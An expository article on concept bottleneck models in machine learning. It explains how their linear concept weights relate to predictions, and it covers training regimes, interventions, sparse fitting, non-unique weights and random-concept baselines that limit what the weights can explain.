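# Concept bottleneck models and whether their learned weights explain predictions

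## How a concept bottleneck model makes a prediction

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first scores an input, usually an image, on a list of attributes that people have names for, such as "black wing" or "long beak". It then computes its prediction only from those scores. The attributes are the concepts, and the list of scores is the bottleneck because all the information the second step gets about the input passes through it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and ran the experiments that most later work starts from.

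The idea predates concept bottleneck models. By 2009 researchers had built face and animal recognisers that used named attributes, but neural networks that predict the answer directly from pixels later overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues then built named attributes into a modern network. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) counted two papers for 2020 and fifty for 2025 in their survey of the field, *What's in the Bottle?*. More than 80% of the papers they surveyed work only with images.

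Given a knee X-ray, an ordinary network outputs only a severity grade for the arthritis. A concept bottleneck model also outputs scores for "bone spurs" and "joint space narrowing". A radiologist can compare those scores with the X-ray and, if the rule that combines them is simple enough, see how much each one moved the grade. People rely on that last step when they offer a model's learned weights as the explanation of its predictions.

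### From image to scores to output

Write $x$ for the input. The first stage, the concept predictor, is a function $g$ that turns $x$ into $k$ numbers $c_1, \dots, c_k$, one concept score per concept. For images it is typically a deep neural network, and its inner steps are as opaque as any other network's. The second stage, the aggregator, is a function $f$ that turns the scores into the output, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. Koh and colleagues left the form of $f$ open. In practice, Knab and colleagues found, linear layers are by far the most popular choice, and a linear aggregator is a weighted sum:

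$$y = b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of concept $j$, which is set during training and is the same for every image. The constant $b$ is the output when every score is zero. If the model predicts a quantity, such as a severity grade, then $y$ is the prediction. If it predicts yes or no, $y$ is a logit, a number on an unbounded scale that a fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid, converts into a probability. A model with many classes computes one such sum for each class, each with its own weights. The bird classifier of Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts and 200 species, so it has 22,400 weights.

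Take a toy classifier for a single species, with two concepts and $b = 0$, and give it one photograph.

| Concept | Weight | Concept score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| black wing | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| long beak | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The output is 0.65, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.66. For this photograph, "long beak" added more than twice as much to the output as "black wing", because the wing score was close to zero. Someone who had only the weights would instead call "black wing" four times as important as "long beak".

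A concept's weight is the change in the output per unit of change in the concept's score, and it is the same for every image. The concept's contribution is its weight times its score for a particular image. When scores differ enough, ranking concepts by contribution gives a different order from ranking them by weight, and the two quantities are easily confused. *CBX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which raters judge such explanations, describes these models as predicting from weighted concept activations, drops contributions below 0.010, and prints the rest under the label "normalized weight".

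A concept's contribution also depends on the baseline. The figures of 0.20 and 0.45 compare this bird with an imaginary one that scores zero on both concepts. Suppose the average training photograph scores 0.6 on "black wing" and 0.8 on "long beak". Measured against that average, the wing contributes 2.0 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −1.0 and the beak contributes 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.05. The wing now has the larger effect, and it lowers the species' score. Both calculations are correct for the same model and photograph, so a claim that one concept "contributed most" is incomplete without a stated baseline.

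### Hard and soft scores

The toy example uses soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, like a probability. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces this choice to Koh and colleagues, who passed probabilities or raw logits to the aggregator. It contrasts soft scores with hard scores, which were proposed in 2022. With hard scores, the concept predictor still computes a probability, but the aggregator receives only a yes or no sampled from it. A simpler way to get a hard score is to threshold the probability at 0.5.

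The choice changes what a contribution looks like. Cut at 0.5, the wing score becomes 0 and the beak score 1, and the contributions become 0 and 0.5. If the same two weights multiplied logits instead, the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 would enter as roughly −2.2 and 2.2, and the contributions would be −4.4 and 1.1. An absent concept adds nothing on the yes-or-no scale and pulls hard on the logit scale. (A real model would learn different weights for each scale, so a reader who wants to interpret a weight has to know which one it multiplies.)

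Most models in the survey by Knab and colleagues use soft scores. These are easier to optimise and can express degrees, which matters for a concept like "blurry". They have two known drawbacks. A score near zero could mean weak evidence that the concept is present, evidence that it is absent, or that the image does not show the relevant part, and the aggregator treats all three alike. Soft scores are also more prone to leakage, meaning that they carry information beyond whether, or how far, the concept is present.

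### Three ways to train the two stages

Training requires images annotated with the final label and a value for each concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training on these images.

In independent training, the two stages never meet until the model is in use. The concept predictor learns to match the annotations from the image, and the aggregator learns to predict the label from the annotations themselves. In sequential training, the developer trains the concept predictor first, freezes it, and then fits the aggregator to the scores it produces, mistakes included. In joint training, both stages learn at once by minimising a combined loss:

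$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, a_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

$L_Y$ measures the error on the label $y_i$, $L_C$ measures the error on the annotated value $a_{ij}$ of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept error relative to the label error. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer is not trained to match the concepts. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

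*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) summarizes the trade-offs between three ways of training the model. Joint training often predicts best, but the concept scores can drift from what their names mean. Independent training keeps the scores closest to their human meaning, but the aggregator is trained on clean annotations and then receives noisy predictions. Sequential training removes this mismatch and still keeps the label from changing the scores. Knab and colleagues found no dominant practice.

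The training regime determines what a concept's weight describes. After independent training, the weight describes how human annotations of the concept relate to the label. After sequential training, it describes how the network's concept scores relate to the label, which is a different relation wherever those scores are wrong. In joint training, the scores and weights adjust to each other, and how well a score matches its named concept depends on how large $\lambda$ was.

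### Interventions

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept score by hand and the model recomputes the output. If a birdwatcher sees that the wing in the photograph is black, she raises that concept's score from 0.1 to 1.0. The concept's weight is 2.0, so the logit rises by 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8, to 2.45, and the probability rises from 0.66 to 0.92. With a linear aggregator, the effect of any intervention on the logit can be calculated in advance by multiplying the concept's weight by the change in its score.

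Correcting a concept this way requires two things. First, the corrected value must be on the scale that the aggregator expects. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models run on logits, so they could not enter a 1 for "present". They used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data, and the 5th percentile for "absent". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that, to make interventions feasible, these models typically assume yes-or-no concepts and split an attribute with several values, such as wing colour, into one yes-or-no concept per value. Second, the model must have no side channel, a route from image to output that bypasses the concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can cleanly change a single concept in a model with a side channel, because the side channel may carry the same information.

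### The experiments of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading knee arthritis from X-rays in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that follows patients over several years. They had 36,369 observations (one knee at one visit) from 4,172 patients. The target was a four-level severity grade, and the concepts were ten features that radiologists had graded on each X-ray, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The second task was naming the species in Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers had marked 312 attributes in the photographs. Because those marks were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote, and kept the 112 attributes that were then present in at least ten species.

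The bird models used a linear aggregator, but the X-ray models used a small three-layer network. Half of the original evidence therefore comes from models that have no single weight for each concept.

| Model | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
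| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

X-ray errors are root mean square errors, on a grade from 0 to 3 in the first column and on standardised concepts in the second. The bottleneck did not increase error on X-rays. On birds it increased error by between two and seven percentage points, with the smallest increase for the joint model. An ordinary network has no concept scores, so for the last row Koh and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple predictors of each concept from the network's internal activations. The probes did clearly worse than the bottleneck models, which supports building the concepts in rather than looking for them afterwards.

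To test interventions, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert with an oracle that supplied the annotated value of any concept. On X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model improved the most when the oracle corrected all ten concepts, as expected, since its aggregator had learned from true values. A joint model with a small $\lambda$ of 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts. When they replaced the three-layer aggregator with a linear one, interventions helped less, although accuracy before intervention was similar. They said they did not know why. On birds, they corrected whole groups of concepts at a time, such as all the wing colours, in random order, and the gain was large only after they had corrected several groups.

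In another test, the birds were pasted onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared against one type of place in training and a different type in testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. Many species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and the background is a weaker clue to the concept than to the species.

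Later work suggests that these results depend on how the CUB dataset is labeled. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found that 72 of 123 papers on these models used CUB, so a flaw in it could affect much of the research. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, then found that its species-level labels agree with what annotators marked in the individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Their best classifier trained on the per-photograph annotations alone identified 37.5% of species correctly, whereas the 2020 models got 76–80% of species and around 97% of the species-level concept labels right. A single crowdworker annotated each photograph, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, but a concept predictor that relied only on what each picture shows could hardly agree with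 the species-level labels 97% of the time.

The gain from interventions also depends on the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues built a synthetic task, sorting pictures of robots into two types, in which they knew the true rule. With the rule's own concepts, corrections from a perfect oracle raised a standard concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. The same kind of correction lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6% when the concept labels came from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The researchers attribute this drop to leakage, meaning that the aggregator had come to depend on extra information in the scores, which the corrections removed. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a milder version of this effect, in which soft, jointly trained models lose some accuracy partway through a series of corrections,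 while hard models start with low accuracy and improve slowly.

People may not correct concepts as reliably as an oracle does. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants, using independently trained models with six concepts and a linear aggregator. When telling two sparrow species apart, participants scored 73% unaided, 79% with the model's label, 82% with the label and its concepts, and 83% when they could also change the concepts. Only the last two scores differed significantly from the unaided score, and neither differed significantly from the score with the label alone. About a third of those who could intervene never did. The rest scored 86%, which does beat the label alone, though they may have been more motivated from the start. When participants sorted fraudulent emails from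 legitimate ones, where the concepts were vaguer, intervening did not help. The screen showed only whether each concept was detected, so the studies did not test whether showing people the weights helps.

### The case for reading the weights

The usual alternative is to explain an opaque model after the fact. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the common method of approximating a complex model around a single input with a simpler model that people can read. The coefficients then describe the approximation, not the original model. If the approximation fits badly, the explanation is wrong about the original model, and the reader may have no way to tell. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, write that a main reason for interest in models with built-in explanations is that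 methods applied afterwards struggle to capture how a model processes its inputs.

With a linear aggregator, the contributions plus $b$ equal the output exactly for every image, because the model computes the output by adding them up. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) makes this argument for a model that detects pain in sheep from their faces. The model predicts one of three pain levels by applying a linear map to scores for facial states such as flat ears or partly closed eyes, so anyone can look up how much each state adds to each level's logit. However, the scores within each facial region always sum to one, so a constant added to all of that region's weights can be offset elsewhere, and the data do not fully determine the weights. *FaCT* (2025) keeps the exact sum but lets the weights vary from image to image, so no single list of weights holds for every input.

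Koh and colleagues also argue that a bottleneck model makes it easier to test whether a concept affects the prediction, because one can change the concept's score and look at the output. If a probe finds "joint space narrowing" inside an ordinary network, it is hard to check whether that concept affects the grade, since nobody knows how to change it in the network's activations without changing anything else.

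I think this case is strong but narrow in scope. It establishes only that the second stage is transparent.

### Three things "explain" can mean

The claim that "the weights explain the prediction" can mean three things, and the exact sum secures only one of them.

An explanation of a prediction can describe how the model combined its concept scores into its output, for example, "The logit was 0.65 because 'black wing' added 0.20 and 'long beak' added 0.45." For a linear aggregator without a side channel, such an explanation is true by arithmetic and would stay true if someone shuffled the concept names.

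An explanation can be an account of the input, stating which features of the image the output depended on. "The model chose this species because of the bird's beak" is a claim about pixels. It is true only if the score called "long beak" depends on the beak, and the weights contain no information about that because the model applies them only after computing the scores. In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues separate this kind of account from an account of the calculation. If a model bypasses its concept scores, the account of the calculation is false. If it uses the scores faithfully but its "curved beak" score tracks cues to the species elsewhere in the picture, the account of the calculation still holds and the account of the input is false.

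An explanation can also describe the world, by stating what drives the true label, or what drives people's preferences if the model predicts those. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) made a similar distinction for Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among its input features. Using linear models, they argued that an explanation can be true to the model or true to the data, and that the right choice depends on the application. Different choices worked better in their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery.

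Koh and colleagues cautioned from the start that their interventions change a predicted concept inside the model, "not that concept in reality". In their example, knee swelling might accompany severe arthritis without causing it, so that inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis. A model can still put a large weight on swelling, and correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the model's predicted arthritis grade.

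## How concepts are chosen and the weights fitted

Koh and colleagues could train their models because people had already labeled the concepts in the X-rays and bird photographs. Few image collections have such labels, and adding them is slow and expensive. Since 2022 many researchers have instead attached concepts to networks that were already trained. Knab and colleagues separate two decisions in any such method: which concepts to use and how to detect each one in an image. Post-hoc models, label-free models and VLG-CBM differ in these decisions but use the same underlying arithmetic.

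The pretrained network, or backbone, turns an image into an embedding, a list $z$ of $d$ unnamed numbers. A linear layer turns the embedding into $k$ concept scores, $c = Pz$, where each row of the matrix $P$ corresponds to one concept. Developers train the model sequentially by freezing the backbone, setting $P$, and then fitting the linear aggregator. The concept predictor's final step is linear, which limits what the fitted weights can mean.

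### Post-hoc models

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, first took concepts from image collections annotated for other purposes. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, benchmarks of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, they used 170 concepts from Broden, a collection labelled with objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness. To turn "stripes" into a row of $P$, they computed embeddings for 50 pairs of images, with and without stripes, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The vector $v$, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points from "no stripes" towards "stripes". An image's score for the concept is $v \cdot z / \lVert v \rVert^2$, which measures how far its embedding extends in that direction.

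They also built a version that needs no labelled images. CLIP places images and text in one embedding space, so the vector for "stripes" can be CLIP's embedding of the word. The concept list came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". They collected everything ConceptNet links to each class by one of five relations, such as "has a" or "made of", which gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100. This version works only if the backbone is CLIP's image encoder.

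The bottleneck lowered accuracy substantially on some tasks and very little on others. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 70.1% for the original model to 52.0% with the Broden concepts and 60.0% with the ConceptNet ones. On skin lesions, a model using eight dermatological features scored 0.947, against 0.963 for the original, where 1 means that every malignant lesion is ranked above every benign one. A hybrid version recovers most of the loss through a residual connection, a side channel that bypasses the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer the weights as explanations. Their model for the class "rose" has large weights on "flower", "thorns" and "red", and their lesion model uses "blue-whitish veil" as a sign of malignancy, as dermatologists do.

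### Label-free models

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the need for both the labelled images and a CLIP backbone. They got their concepts by asking GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They then deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and concepts that CLIP hardly detects anywhere in the training images, along with anything too close in meaning to a class name, since a concept called "lemon" would explain nothing about the class "lemon".

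To compute scores, they first had CLIP rate how well every concept matches every training image. They then trained $P$ so that each concept's score rose and fell with CLIP's ratings across those images. To measure agreement, they standardised the scores and ratings, cubed every entry, and took the cosine between the two lists. Cubing gives the most weight to the images in which a concept is strongest. They dropped any concept whose agreement on held-out images stayed below 0.45, since the backbone's embedding apparently could not express it.

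The method produced 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, 211 for the CUB birds, and 4,505 for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, the model reached 71.95% accuracy, against 76.13% for the original network. Oikarinen and colleagues also fitted a sparse layer directly to the embedding, without named concepts. This did slightly better than the concept model on ImageNet, at 74.35%, but worse on CIFAR-10, at 82.96% against 86.40%.

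### VLG-CBM

Some label-free concepts, such as "loud music", are not visible in any photograph, and others often fail to match the image. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) kept the language model's lists but checked them with Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around whatever matches it. For each training image, they ran the detector with the concepts listed for that image's class and kept the boxes above a confidence threshold. They discarded concepts that got no box in any image. This gave every image a yes-or-no label for every remaining concept, and they trained $P$ on those labels as an ordinary classifier. They also added training images cropped to a single box and labelled with only that box's concept.

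The detector's labels contain errors. The detector searched each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class, so any other concept counts as absent even when plainly visible. The concept labels therefore carry information about the class before training starts, which matters for the weights.

Srivastava and colleagues then standardised each concept's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the training images. A negative score therefore means "less than average", but it is shown as "NOT" followed by the concept's name in explanations from both label-free models and VLG-CBM. On CUB, these "NOT" entries made up 23.1% of the label-free model's top-five contributions and 0.6% of VLG-CBM's.

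### Fitting a sparse aggregator

With thousands of concepts, an ordinary fit gives every class a nonzero weight on nearly every concept, and nobody can read the result. All three pipelines therefore add a penalty called the elastic net to the prediction error:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \sum_i L\big(Wc_i + b,\; y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \Big[\, \alpha \sum_{m,j} |W_{mj}| \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum_{m,j} W_{mj}^2 \Big]$$

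Here $c_i$ is the list of concept scores for image $i$, $y_i$ is its class, $L$ is the classification error, and $W_{mj}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $m$. The constant $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ of joint training) sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ divides the penalty between two parts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the same form with slightly different constants.

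Shrinking a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the absolute-value part of the penalty as much as shrinking it from 1.02 to 1.01, so weights that contribute little to accuracy go to zero. The same change reduces the squared part less when the weight is small, so the squared part shrinks weights without making them zero, and concepts that carry the same information tend to share the weight between them.

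Oikarinen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so their penalty consists almost entirely of the weights' absolute values, and chose $\lambda$ to leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Srivastava and colleagues start with a $\lambda$ so large that almost all weights are zero, then lower it in steps until the average class has about five nonzero weights. They then delete the smallest weights to reach the target exactly. The developers chose the number of concepts to make the explanations readable, so an explanation with five concepts is not evidence that five features identify the class.

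### Why the data may not determine the weights

Suppose an engineer trains a linear classifier directly on the embedding, without any concepts. For one class its output is $u \cdot z$, plus a constant. A concept model with weights $w$ outputs

$$w^\top c = w^\top P z = (P^\top w) \cdot z .$$

The two models agree on every possible embedding exactly when $P^\top w = u$, a system of $d$ equations in $k$ unknowns. If the concept vectors span the embedding space, the system has a solution for every $u$, so weights on the named concepts can reproduce any linear classifier on the embedding. If the concepts also outnumber the dimensions, the system has infinitely many solutions. Adding any vector $n$ with $P^\top n = 0$ to a solution leaves every prediction unchanged, and there are $k - d$ independent directions for such vectors.

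Suppose each bird's embedding has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and there are three concepts, "black wings" ($c_1 = x_1$), "black tail" ($c_2 = x_2$) and "black plumage" ($c_3 = x_1 + x_2$). If the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, any concept weights of the form $(t,\, t,\, 1-t)$ give that output for every bird.

| Weights on wings, tail, plumage | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
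| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| (−1, −1, 2) | 4 | 6 |

These rows contradict each other if they are read as explanations. In the first row, the species is recognised by its wings and tail, and plumage is irrelevant. In the second, only plumage matters, and in the last, black wings are evidence against the species. The models give the same output for every photograph, so no set of photographs can distinguish them. But if someone raises the wing score by 1 and leaves the other two alone, the output changes by 1, 0, 0.5, 1/3 or −1, depending on the row. The outputs can differ because this intervention creates a combination of scores that no image can produce.

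The penalty settles the matter. Among the exact fits, the sum of absolute values is $2|t| + |1-t|$, which is smallest at $t = 0$ and gives (0, 0, 1). The sum of squares is $3t^2 - 2t + 1$, which is smallest at $t = 1/3$ and gives (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). An elastic net with $\alpha$ of one half or more also gives (0, 0, 1). In general the elastic net has a single best set of weights whenever both of its parts are switched on, so repeated fits on the same data return the same explanation. That stability comes from the penalty, and it can look like a discovery about the birds. (A real fit also gives up a little accuracy to reduce the penalty, so it would shrink these weights somewhat.)

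The choice also depends on the units. Suppose the plumage score were four times smaller, $(x_1 + x_2)/4$. Using plumage alone would then require a weight of 4 and give a penalty of 4, while using wings and tail would still give a penalty of 2. The weights with the smallest absolute sum are now (1, 1, 0), so the explanation no longer includes plumage. Standardising the scores, as label-free models and VLG-CBM do, at least makes the choice independent of arbitrary units.

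Whether this happens in a real model depends on how many concepts it has. The table compares the label-free models with the embeddings of their backbones.

| Dataset | Embedding dimensions | Concepts | Spare directions per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 128 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 824 | 0 |
| CUB | 512 | 211 | 0 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,048 | 2,202 | at least 154 |
| ImageNet | 2,048 | 4,505 | at least 2,457 |

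The zeros depend on the assumptions that the embeddings vary in every dimension and that no concept vector is a combination of the others. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the first assumption, citing evidence that a network's embeddings tend to lie on or near a surface with only $m$ dimensions, far fewer than the embedding has. If that surface is flat, only $m$ equations have to hold, which leaves $k - m$ spare directions, so a model with 211 concepts could have many. If the surface is curved, the exact argument fails for a linear aggregator, but many different weights may still predict almost equally well.

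### Random and irrelevant concepts

The derivation never used the concepts' names. Any set of vectors that spans the embedding space should therefore support an accurate classifier, even vectors that stand for nothing. Srivastava and colleagues proved a version of this for a matrix $P$ filled with random numbers. If $E(k)$ is the average squared error of the best aggregator in reproducing a given classifier $u$, and $s$ is the largest variance of the embedding in any direction, then

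$$E(k) \le s \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big) \lVert u \rVert^2 \;\text{ for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \;\text{ for } k \ge d .$$

The $k$ random vectors span a random $k$-dimensional subspace of the embedding space. The aggregator can exactly reproduce the component of $u$ in that subspace, and the rest is lost. On average, this component accounts for a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $u$, so each added random concept lowers the bound by the same amount until nothing is lost at $k = d$.

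Schmalwasser and colleagues show how an aggregator could reproduce the original classifier's predictions from random concepts. If the embeddings lie in a flat $m$-dimensional subspace and there are at least $m$ random concepts, the aggregator can rebuild each embedding exactly from its concept scores and then apply the original classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with random vectors rose with the number of vectors and approached that of the model without a bottleneck. Post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBM models with real concept lists did only marginally better than the same number of random vectors.

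In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept list for ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, with random strings of letters, and in another run with vocabulary from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. A vision-language model supplied the target scores, as it would for real concepts. Both concept bottleneck models reached over 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the raw embedding. Anyone reading their weights would find meaningless strings or legal terms presented as the reasons a photograph shows a particular object.

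These experiments show that accuracy is poor evidence that a concept list is meaningful. The scores in a model with a sensible list may still be right, since a "striped" score could follow stripes closely even if a random score would have given the same accuracy. The sums are also still exact, even in the Roman-law model, so they correctly describe how the model calculated its prediction.

### Comparing models at a fixed number of concepts

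Srivastava and colleagues proposed to compare models only when they use equally few concepts. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\mathrm{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{m=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{mj} \neq 0\}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Rebuilding an embedding from random scores generally takes many of them at once. If each class may use only five, a random list should do badly, and a list whose concepts match the classes should do well. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5.

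| Dataset and backbone | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

The limit works as intended in the first five rows, but the last row is a serious exception. With only five random concepts per species, the model identified 68.91% of the birds, well above the label-free model and within seven points of VLG-CBM. This is probably because the backbone had already learned to tell the same 200 species apart. Its embedding separates them so well that, out of 512 random directions, the fit can find five that pick out almost any species. A low NEC keeps explanations short, and with a weaker backbone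 it also reduces the accuracy that meaningless concepts can reach. If the backbone has already learned the classes, however, high accuracy at a low NEC does not show that the concepts are meaningful.

The case for NEC is stronger as a condition for presenting a model honestly. People often fit a model with many weights and then display only the five largest. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all the other weights from several CUB models and checked how many predictions changed. For the label-free model, 49.21% changed. For LaBo and LM4CV, two other methods that take concepts from a language model, 81.40% and 98.34% changed. For VLG-CBM, which was fitted with five weights per class from the start, only 0.12% changed. A top-five list from the label-free model thus describes a classifier that disagrees with the full model on about half of the bird images.

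### Few concepts per class, most concepts overall

NEC counts the weights of one class at a time, but a classifier compares all its classes to make a prediction. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the active concepts for each image. A concept is active for an image if its score is not zero and at least one class has a nonzero weight on it. On ImageNet, the label-free model had an average of 4,238 active concepts per image, or 93.74% of its concepts. VLG-CBM had 3,019, or 70.21%, although its NEC was 5.

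The two counts are consistent. With 1,000 classes and five weights per class, the aggregator has 5,000 nonzero weights, spread across thousands of different concepts. The concept scores are almost never exactly zero, because an embedding is rarely exactly perpendicular to a concept vector. So nearly every concept with a nonzero weight for any class affects that class's logit and, through it, the final probabilities.

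This count is strict, since a concept that changes the probability of "chainsaw" by a trillionth on a sparrow image counts as much as one that decides between two kinds of sparrow. People usually ask why a model chose one class over another, and for VLG-CBM, answering that takes about ten weights. But it is false to list five concepts as everything the prediction used, and counting class by class makes that mistake easy.

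Schrodi and colleagues propose filtering the scores for each image as a remedy. Their best variant subtracts a learned offset from each score, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The aggregator then adds up what is left. With 42 of 3,000 concepts active per image, it reached 79.32% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.78% for VLG-CBM and 80.9% for the original network. When they allowed fewer active concepts, accuracy fell quickly with random concepts but held up with their own.

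Schrodi and colleagues also reversed the order of the earlier pipelines, which wrote a list of concepts and then looked for them in the embedding. They broke the embeddings of training images down into recurring components and treated those as the concepts. This avoids assuming that the backbone has learned the concepts a language model lists, but the components have no names. Schrodi and colleagues display them as sample image patches. When they used GPT-4o to name the components, many names were poor, especially for abstract components, and they had to correct them by hand. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar pipeline in which multimodal language models name and score the extracted concepts. The pipeline then rebuilds each image's embedding from a sparse set of concepts and trains the classifier on the rebuilt version.

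### Putting a non-linear step before the scores

Tapli and colleagues attribute the success of random words to what they call the linearity problem. If $P$ and $W$ are both plain matrices, the model computes $WPz$, and the product $WP$ is a single matrix that a developer could have trained without any concepts. They conclude that the concept layer is redundant and that the model's behaviour does not depend on the concept list. This is a fair description of models with long lists and many weights, but it is too strong in general. With fewer concepts than dimensions, $WP$ cannot equal every matrix, and a tight limit on nonzero weights restricts it further, as the results for random lists at an NEC of 5 show.

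Tapli and colleagues first propose evaluating a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores from a vision-language model, convert them into probabilities $p_j$ that sum to one, and compute the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 probabilities are equal. On ImageNet100, concepts written by GPT-3 averaged 3.66, Roman-law terms 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much narrower on CUB, where the human-annotated attributes scored 4.31 and Roman-law terms 4.49, even though those attributes were chosen to describe birds. Tapli and colleagues say that no single threshold is suitable because the values depend on the vision-language model.

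The second proposal changes the concept predictor. It puts a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers, so the scores are no longer a linear function of the embedding. A linear model's accuracy hardly changed when random words replaced the GPT-3 concepts, but the non-linear model lost roughly 25 points on ImageNet100, so its accuracy does depend on the concept list. Its accuracy had started between 80% and 90%, however, so even after the drop it was far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. The aggregator could therefore still get a great deal of information about the class from the scores for meaningless words.

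The weights are also still not unique after this change. The aggregator and the second linear layer of the concept predictor still multiply into one matrix, which now acts on the predictor's hidden units instead of on the embedding. If there are more concepts than hidden units, infinitely many sets of weights again give identical predictions.

The non-linear step lowers accuracy. Tapli and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy by distillation, training the aggregator to imitate the outputs of a linear classifier on the raw embedding as well as to predict the labels. This raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.27% to 85.47%. However, the linear classifier never used the concepts, so the concept weights are fitted partly to reproduce outputs that don't depend on them. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to check distilled models for leakage.

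## What a linear weight says and does not say

Suppose every concept score is correct, so that "striped" is high for striped animals and low for all others. Suppose also that the data determine a single best set of weights, which they do not when a linear concept layer has more concepts than the embedding has dimensions. A weight then gives the change in the output when its concept's score rises by one unit and the other scores stay the same. People often read more into it, such as how important the concept is or whether it counts for or against the label.

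### Units and baselines

A linear model that predicts how highly people will rate a photograph might score "sharp" from 0 to 1 and give it a weight of 2.0. If the developer switches the score to a percentage, the weight becomes 0.02 and every prediction stays the same, so readers can't interpret the size of a weight without knowing the unit.

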